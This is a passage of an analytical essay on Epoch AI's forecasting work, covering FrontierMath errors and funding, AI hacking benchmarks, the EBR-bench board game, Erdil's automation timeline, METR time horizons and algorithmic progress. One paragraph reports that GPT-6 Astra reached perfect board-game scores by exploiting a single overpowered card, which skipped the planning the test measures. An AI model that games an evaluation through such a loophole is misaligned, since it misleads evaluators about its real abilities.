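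Besiroglu also said that a set of problems OpenAI had not seen would allow an independent check. In its fuller statement, Epoch said that this set was still unfinished and that OpenAI would receive the 50 questions but not the solutions. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. Its later collection of unsolved mathematics problems has different terms. *Open Problems* states that Epoch alone owns the collection and will sell anyone access to the programs that check solutions. OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

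### From under 2% to 98%

Independent testing initially made o3 look weaker than OpenAI had claimed. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version and measured about 10%, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. OpenAI said it had tuned this version for speed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the scores may also have differed because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, let the model compute for longer, or tested on 180 problems where Epoch used 290.

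Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Tester | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of several | Epoch | Original set | Under 2% |
| December 2024 | o3, before release | OpenAI | Original set | 25% |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | Epoch | Larger set | About 10% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Epoch | Tier 4 | 31% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Epoch | Tier 4, corrected | 88% |
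| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tier 4, corrected | 98% |

The June figure comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which also reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, had scored below 10% on Tier 4 at the start of the year. The September figure is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so a score of 98% means missing one problem.

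OpenAI's privileged access to problems does not explain the rise in scores. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, but not the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it could not. The hidden problems may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that access didn't help. But Claude Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which had no access, and Epoch tested it with its standard scaffold.

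Errors in the benchmark are a more serious complication. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these made up 42% of the original 350.

In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems had errors. If every error made a problem impossible to get right, a perfect model could have scored only 62% before the correction, and GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% would mean it had solved half of the sound problems. Part of the jump from 31% to 88% therefore came from correcting the test. Even so, going from half of the sound problems to nearly all within eight months is very fast progress.

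The errors also undermine one of Epoch's own attempts to temper expectations. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published in October 2025, Epoch researcher Greg Burnham estimated how much of the benchmark the models of the time could solve. Between them, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Burnham knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, assumed 10% to be cautious, and concluded that about 20% were probably beyond those models. Since 42% turned out to have errors, many of the problems that seemed out of reach may have been flawed. Models had perhaps already solved most of the sound problems, although some errors may not have prevented a model from giving the expected answer.

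The first FrontierMath scores were evidence of what AI could not do. Within weeks, later scores showed how quickly AI was improving, and readers who had taken the first ones as a sign of a lasting limit had reason to revise their expectations.

Epoch has since moved to unsolved problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Scores on the original FrontierMath started close to that level, but solving one of these problems produces a new mathematical result.

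### Finding software flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describing it as a leap in hacking ability, and gave it first to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Sceptics suspected that this was marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and treated *discovery* (finding a weakness in a program) separately from *exploit development* (working out how to use a known weakness, for example to run an attacker's code).

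For exploit development, Epoch combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a single scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview. They had also relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, which cannot show which model is better.

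Evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were also searching much harder:

flaws found = search effort × flaws found per unit of effort

A 262% increase is a factor of 3.6. If the organisations put 3.6 times as much effort into searching, the model may have been no better at it than its predecessors.

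The data transfer program curl was a stricter test because experts and other AI tools had already examined it closely. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite security researchers. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the main gain was in sorting the results. A model that can write a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves people from checking false alarms.

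This review suggested that Mythos Preview was more than hype, but not a huge leap in both skills. Epoch was clear that the model posed a practical danger, and expected its wide release to force companies to patch software much faster.

ExploitBench, one of the new tests that let Epoch tell the best models apart in June, needed replacing by September because GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. Epoch had also noted that no benchmark for discovering flaws still left room for higher scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one that does, in which models attack real systems that contain no planted flaws. Astra did better than its predecessor and found previously unknown flaws, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category.

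### A board game that models learnt to play

Epoch's firmest negative claim of 2026 was about learning from experience. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, the board-game test mentioned earlier. Epoch chose *Earthborne Rangers*, a wilderness adventure played with cards, because it is obscure enough that models probably had not memorised it. Models received the rules and could take notes between games. Their score was the number of objectives they completed, out of 21.

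Over 30 games, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human's 20 objectives. The models kept making the same tactical mistake. In this game, damage takes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to damage, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, so their days were half as long. They also kept choosing similar decks instead of trying others. Detailed advice from an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

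Epoch interpreted this as evidence that AI was still fairly limited by the kinds of task it had trained on. It added that a better set-up might produce better results, and Generality Labs, an auditing company it hired, agreed. One troublesome setting was the limit on how much text a model could accumulate before software replaced its history with a summary. Lowering the limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points and cut Claude Fable 5's by 12.

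By autumn the picture had changed. To measure learning, Epoch now compared models that could practise with models that could not:

learning score = objectives after ten games − objectives after only two games

In July, the gain in objectives was around zero or negative. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one set-up and other leading models had gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. The human sample is small, as only 13 players completed the experiment.

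Astra's first results were higher still. It achieved a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Epoch then banned the card because it let players skip most of the planning that the benchmark should measure. The ban could look like changing the standard after a model had met it, especially as the best human player had used the same trick. Epoch checked that the ban hardly affected several other leading models, and Astra's published score comes from games without the card.

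The July finding may have been accurate for the models and set-up that Epoch tested, but it no longer described leading AI only about three months later. In October Epoch reported similar gains on another game, *Slay the Spire*. Models could barely win it months earlier, but they were now winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

### Doubts about AI or about measurement

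In most of this work, Epoch is sceptical about measurement. It spent much of its effort on faults that made models score too low, which an organisation that mainly wanted to play down AI would have little reason to look for. Epoch improved the tools that had held models back on SWE-bench Verified and repaired faulty problems in FrontierMath. At first it underestimated the errors in both benchmarks, and so gave too much weight to models' failures.

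Burnham's essay and the July report on EBR-bench went further, inferring from failed attempts that something was beyond current models. Both soon looked too pessimistic. A low score can come from bad tools, an unfair test or a skill that developers have not yet tried to train, all of which they can fix quickly.

A high score on short, well-defined tasks does not show that AI can do a whole job. This narrower warning has held up better, and METR's maintainers supported it using Epoch's own data. It gives people who equate benchmark scores with automation a reason to expect slower economic effects, but little reason to expect AI's abilities to improve more slowly.

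## The argument that full automation is decades away

No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing whole jobs, so forecasters have to use indirect evidence such as revenue, computing power and the pace of research. In April 2025, Erdil used all three in the *Gradient Updates* essay mentioned earlier to argue that AI was probably about 20 years away from automating all remote work. He put the chance of this happening within ten years at around 30%. Given his 20-year median, this implies about a 20% chance for 2035 to 2045 and a 50% chance for later.

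His argument has three premises. The AI industry's revenue will grow more slowly as it gets larger. AI will not be able to speed up its own development dramatically without far more chips and data. And AI will at first need about as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces.

### Whether revenue growth will slow

Erdil complained that people often extrapolate "AI progress" without saying which trend. He chose to extrapolate Nvidia's revenue because the company reports it every quarter and sells chips to both AI developers and large technology companies. He then needed to know how much revenue would correspond to full automation of remote work.

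Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages:

US GDP × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ $7.4 trillion a year

The United States makes up about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying the US figure by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most other countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. That spending would have to grow 200-fold, or double 7.6 times, to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, this matches Erdil's estimate of seven to eight years.

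Erdil did not expect growth to continue at that pace. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, rising from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's revenue had risen linearly since early 2023, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to the annual rate. If that continued, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil considered this far too pessimistic and preferred a path between linear growth and the faster pace, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

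The date depends heavily on that percentage. If revenue starts at $100 billion and the first doubling takes one year, a 30% fall with each doubling means the second takes 1.4 years (1 ÷ 0.7), the third takes two years and the seventh takes 8.5.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 34 |
| 50% (straight-line growth) | About 200 |

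Erdil wrote that any slowdown would lead to a forecast of multiple decades. The table does not support this, since a fall of 10% per doubling adds only about three years. His own figure of 30% gives a date well after his 20-year median, although a higher starting figure would make that date earlier.

A more basic objection is that Nvidia's revenue measures how much money goes into AI, not how much work AI does. A commenter made this point on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Sharmake had posted a copy of the essay. Companies buy chips in the hope of future income, and may be disappointed. Erdil's date could also be too late. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and revenue that doubled every year would reach it more than three years sooner.

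Another commenter argued that AI chip sales had grown so fast because manufacturers had switched capacity from other customers to AI companies. That switch can happen only once, and the commenter expected the trend to end between 2027 and 2033.

The doubling had not ended by late 2026. Doubling every year from $100 billion in 2024 would have brought sales to an annual rate of about $460 billion by September 2026, while Erdil's preferred slowdown would have brought them to about $360 billion. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier and equivalent to $463 billion a year.

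Nvidia's revenue also no longer follows the straight line that he cited as evidence of slowing. The latest quarter added $78 billion to the annual rate, almost four times the earlier quarterly increase. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would be a 12% increase, down from 20% in the latest quarter, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

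This weakens Erdil's case that growth in spending will slow early, but not his case that it will slow before spending reaches $20 trillion. If spending doubled every year from its current level, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032. Spending on one company's chips would then equal almost a fifth of the world economy when Erdil wrote, and companies would have had to build enough factories, power plants and data centres to support it. The essay on lead times gives separate reasons to doubt that they could.

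### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Forecasts of full automation within a few years, such as *AI 2027*, usually involve the software-only singularity described earlier. In these forecasts, AI becomes better than people at programming and research before it can do most other jobs. Erdil had three reasons to doubt this:

- Research is messier than writing code and reasoning about results, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general.
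- Researchers need chips and data for experiments, and extra thinking can only partly make up for a lack of them.
- Many important improvements in software seem to work only in very large training runs. If the runs stopped growing, researchers might stop finding such improvements.

The main dispute is over how far thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli's formula for software progress, described earlier, gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so with compute fixed, making progress ten times faster would take about 66 times as much labour (66^0.55 ≈ 10). Companies could supply that labour by running very many copies of an AI researcher. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, no amount of labour would be enough.

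Erdil called his own arguments "not very strong" and thought a software-only singularity would be about 50% likely if they failed. He put the chance at about 10% that, within the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. Together, the two estimates imply roughly a 20% chance that his arguments fail (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1).

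He still expected explosive economic growth, but later, once AI had automated much of the economy and could produce more chips, power and data as well as more ideas.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the first detailed outside evidence, which METR gathered inside Anthropic in October 2026. METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

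Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used the findings to test the feedback loop one link at a time. Better AI has to provide more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce better AI. Davidson thought the evidence for the first link was now much stronger.

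Erdil expected a bottleneck in the link from labour to total effort. Davidson pointed out that progress had roughly doubled in speed even though only labour had accelerated, while compute had kept growing at its usual rate. That ruled out the strictest views, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute, but a shortage of compute was still possible later. It also left open whether algorithms would keep improving if training runs stopped growing, which was one of Erdil's doubts. Davidson concluded that the question of runaway acceleration "could go either way".

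Anthropic's figures on its own research bear on a different part of Erdil's argument, the difficulty of automating a researcher's job. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated it was.

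The ratings use a scale Epoch AI proposed, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means AI does most of the task from general instructions while people supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

The rise since February is hard to reconcile with Erdil's view that AI research should be about as difficult to automate as other remote work, unless other remote work has changed just as quickly. But the estimate has clear weaknesses, since Anthropic's own models did the rating and a share of tasks doesn't measure speed. If Claude completed 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the other 74%, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

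OpenAI's experience is similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still choose research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs its models.

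The evidence therefore weakens Erdil's claims that AI research would not be much easier to automate than remote work in general, and that progress in algorithms would not speed up substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. But a doubling of speed is far short of the tenfold acceleration he gave a 10% chance. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour, while a tenfold increase takes 66 times as much.

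### How much computing power automation would need

Even if AI could do every remote job, there might not be enough chips to run it. Erdil thought that many forecasters expected AI to be far cheaper and faster than people because that is true of the tasks computers already do well. He appealed to *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for computers, and the reverse. Human brains evolved under little pressure to be good at arithmetic, so computers easily outdo them at it. But evolution had a very long time to improve basic skills such as moving around and responding sensibly to changing situations.

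By his estimate, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work closer to what brains do well. Automating the last remote jobs would then take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people doing them.

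To estimate when that much would be available, he assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the current rate. In 20 years a dollar would then buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. He also assumed generous spending of $10 trillion a year:

3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × $10¹³ a year = 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year

Dividing the annual total by the roughly 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives about 10²⁶ FLOP per second. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 8 billion brains do 8 × 10²⁴. The world's data centres would then have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. Erdil considered this a reasonable point at which AI's work might overtake people's in economic importance, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether AI would use computing power more or less efficiently than a brain.

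Erdil raised two objections to his own argument. A company can train an AI worker once and then run any number of copies, and it can use its limited chips to replace the most productive people instead of average ones. He answered that the AI industry already had these advantages and was not earning much from them. Its revenue, in the low tens of billions of dollars, came to about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent chip, roughly the same as the world's economic output per person. Revenue per chip had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out, even though models had become much more capable.

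Counting all human brains is harder to defend. Many people are children, retired or in jobs they cannot do from home, and remote workers work for only part of the day. If the relevant number were one billion brains, the requirement would be one eighth as large.

The date also depends on how quickly the supply of chips grows. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so by Erdil's estimate it matches one brain, and the world's 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 matched about 15 million brains. At the growth rate of 2.6x a year that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, the supply would match 8 billion brains during 2032 and reach Erdil's tenfold margin in early 2035. His 20-year timeline therefore implies that growth in compute slows to an average of about 1.7x a year from the end of 2024. The argument about brains thus depends partly on the argument about revenue, because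 customers have to pay for the chips.

Later evidence has done little to disprove the claim that AI will have only a modest advantage over people at realistic work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the software tasks they complete, which is close to Erdil's figure. Agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen reported that some AI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents in November 2026. That is far more than a researcher's daily pay, although one person may direct many agents that together do the work of a team.

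### Erdil's disagreement with Matthew Barnett

Epoch researchers Erdil and Barnett had the same data but gave very different forecasts on a podcast that Epoch released in March 2025. They were estimating when economic growth would exceed 5% a year, about twice the US rate at the time, for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was around 35 years and Barnett's was 10 to 15. They thought they were probably at or near the two extremes within Epoch. But Barnett pointed out that he was about as far from Dario Amodei, who expected powerful AI within a few years, as he was from Erdil.

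Barnett's argument started with the abilities AI had already mastered: games such as Go in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only two to four such areas remained, the same pace would bring AI with broad human abilities in 10 to 15 years.

Erdil replied that the three successes had taken about nine orders of magnitude of growth in compute, a factor of a billion. He thought only a little more than three further orders of magnitude were likely by 2030, enough for perhaps one more area. He doubted it would be *agency*, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when something unexpected happens. He also suspected AI lacked more abilities than anyone had listed, because solving one problem tended to reveal others.

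He gave examples of models failing at very simple planning. In one test by Colin Fraser, a critic of language models, a model can search ten files for a password. Opening a file costs $1 and finding the password earns $3. The search takes five or six attempts on average, so the best choice is not to play, but models usually played and lost money. When Claude played Pokémon, it took days to get out of a cave, although it had read many guides to the game.

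Barnett had noticed similar failures but thought developers would fix them within a few years, because models kept passing tests soon after critics proposed them. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models had gone from little better than guessing to beating human experts in about a year. But Erdil saw that models kept failing new puzzles that were no harder for a person than the old ones, so he could not tell how many such puzzles were left.

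Barnett thought much of their disagreement was about *transfer*, or how well skills learnt on one kind of task carry over to another. If they carry over well, recordings of people at work might teach a model enough for it to learn the rest through reinforcement learning. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of data showing models carrying out plans would be enough to solve the problem. But nobody had that data, and he could not say how much it would cost to make.

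Barnett also asked why Erdil didn't shorten his forecast further, since each revision had shortened it. In a debate in November 2023, Erdil had given 40 years for AI that could do any remote job. In the podcast he gave 30, and the essay a month later gave 20 years for automating all remote work. A forecaster who keeps revising in one direction may be reacting too slowly to the evidence. Erdil answered that he had not made enough revisions to show a bias. Revenue had changed his mind most, because it had grown faster than he expected.

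Even Erdil's forecast was high by ordinary standards. He thought AI might add about 5% to economic output by 2030 and would more likely than not match the internet's economic impact within ten years. He and Barnett disagreed mostly about much larger changes.

### What METR's time horizons add

Erdil told Barnett that he would change his mind if he saw rapid improvement on a trustworthy test of agency. A good sign would be models becoming competent at games they had not read a guide to. Epoch's own tests now provide some evidence of this. In July 2026, models showed no benefit from practice at its obscure card-based board game, but by October they were learning from experience and scoring above the median human.

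The most widely used measure of progress on longer tasks is METR's *time horizon*. METR asks skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *b* were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, and a model may finish the same task much faster.

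In March 2025, a month before Erdil's essay, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) reported that the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with the six or seven hours the old trend would have given.

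If the faster trend continued, horizons would reach 2,000 hours (a working year) in a little under two years, well before Erdil's median date of 2045. At the older rate, they would get there in about three and a half years.

Statistical problems with the measure do not remove the acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Part of the earlier growth was thus easier than it looked, but the growth since March 2025 has come above that range. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor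 of 2.3 in either direction.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2023 debate with Erdil, shows how hard the individual numbers are to interpret. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's newest model, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her prediction had been much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours turned out to be close to her prediction, although it came from different tasks.

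Most jobs are unlike METR's tasks, which is a bigger problem for using this trend to forecast full automation. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a full day of any job. Its human testers are more like new hires than experienced staff who know the project. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and less definite measures of success.

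Data from inside AI companies suggests the gap is large. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on the company's real work, about a ninth of METR's highest figure.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger still. Naam calculates that, if a model has to succeed 80% of the time, extrapolations of METR's trend give a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. But the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR, so these ratios probably exaggerate the error in METR's own results. The low internal figures are still a serious problem for forecasts that treat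 benchmark tasks as equivalent to ordinary work.

METR's newest tests included some work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's results show the fastest progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which is also where reinforcement learning works best.

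METR's trend therefore weakens Erdil's objection that there was no rapid improvement to extrapolate, and supports Barnett's expectation that models would soon handle much longer tasks, at least in software. Erdil and Barnett also disagreed about whether those skills transfer to work that nobody can grade automatically. That question is still open, and a forecast of full automation by the early 2030s depends on the answer.

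## Epoch's work that supports forecasts of fast progress

Many people who expect AI to take over research or most office work within a few years get their estimates of how fast it is improving from Epoch. Epoch measures how quickly developers add computing power, how much more efficiently they learn to use it, and how quickly models' scores rise as a result. Its researchers have also modelled what would happen to the economy if AI could do most jobs.

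### Growth in training compute

Epoch's oldest evidence for fast progress is that training compute grows 4–5x a year. *Data on AI Models* gives an average of 4.4x a year since 2010, which compounds to about a 2.7 million-fold increase over a decade. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have become 32 times faster in that time. Most of the growth came from developers spending more. For models that ranked in the top ten for compute, Epoch attributed about 40% of the growth to the use of more chips. For those in the top five, the figure was 48%.

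The rate has also been steady, as Epoch AI confirmed in 2024. That gives forecasters some reason to extrapolate the trend, although supply and spending will limit how far they can do so.

### Getting more out of the same compute

Developers also find ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*, and it matters for forecasts because its effect multiplies that of larger training runs. If a developer uses four times as much compute with methods that are three times as efficient, the result is the same as using 12 times as much compute with the old methods. Forecasters call this combined quantity *effective compute*.

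*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an Epoch paper, estimated the rate from how well models predict text. Suppose that a new design with one billion parameters predicts text as well as an old design with two billion. Its effective parameters have doubled. Better methods can raise the effective amount of training data in the same way. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the growth rates add up:

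1 ÷ doubling time of compute = 1 ÷ doubling time of parameters + 1 ÷ doubling time of data

If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, for example, effective compute would double every eight.

The researchers tried many versions of this calculation and chose the one that best predicted data points left out one at a time. Its median estimate was that better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

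A rate of 2.7x a year compounds to about 20,000x over a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study from outside Epoch, disputes the idea that developers gained this steadily and at every scale. Based on experiments, it attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It attributes most of the rest to the switch to compute-optimal training. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. By extrapolation, the switch to transformers gave a gain of about 352x in a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size the researchers used for 2023. For tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might give a gain of only 20x, less than the gain from faster chips.

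If this is right, a forecaster cannot safely assume that algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate without larger training runs. Erdil raised the same concern when he argued that many improvements only work at a large scale. The finding also makes future progress harder to predict, because a trend that came mostly from two big changes could stall for years or jump when somebody finds a third.

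### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The 2024 paper measured how well models predict text, which is a poor guide to what recent models can do. Ordinary benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because they can't distinguish between models that all score near 0% or near 100%. GPT-2 and its much better successor GPT-3 would both score about 0% on FrontierMath, and the best models of 2025 would all score close to 100% on tests from 2019.

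*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to combine short-lived tests into one long scale. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI says the index that grew out of the paper belongs entirely to Epoch.

The method gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, connects them:

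expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. If all of a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a narrow range of ability, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler slope.

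This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. In an invented example, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, and both have a slope of 0.2.

| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 12% | 140 |
| B | 50% | Not tested | 130 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 155 |

Model A is 10 points above the easy benchmark, so its expected score there is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or 88%. It is 10 points below the hard one, so its expected score there is 12%. Models B and C have no test in common, but A's two scores imply that the benchmarks are 20 points apart, which is enough to place C 25 points ahead of B.

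Real data look similar. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, with an ability of 142. The model scored 78% on competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath.

Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance. A computer starts with the same guess for every model and benchmark, then adjusts all the numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to be included.

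The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. This makes one unit on the paper's original scale equal to about 24 points on the index.

Models' scores rose steadily over time, though nothing in the calculation forces them to, since it uses neither release dates nor training compute. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 index points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scores also predicted METR's time horizons, which were not used to calculate them. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had tested and checked it on the others. Ability scores explained 85% of the variation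 in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

### Why Epoch's estimate rose to sixfold a year

With one long scale of ability, Ho and colleagues could estimate algorithmic progress again. They first needed to know how much ability a model gains from compute alone. For this they used three families of Llama models from Meta. Within each family, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so differences in ability should come from differences in compute:

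ability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* represents the quality of the methods. The researchers averaged *k* across the three families, then subtracted the contribution of compute from the ability of each leading model. The remainder, *b*, had risen by 0.297 units a year. With an average *k* of 0.168, this is equivalent to:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6x less compute needed each year

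By this calculation, slightly more than half of the yearly improvement of 0.55 units came from better methods, and the rest came from extra compute. If developers had stopped increasing compute, progress would have continued at about half the speed, provided they could still have found the same methods.

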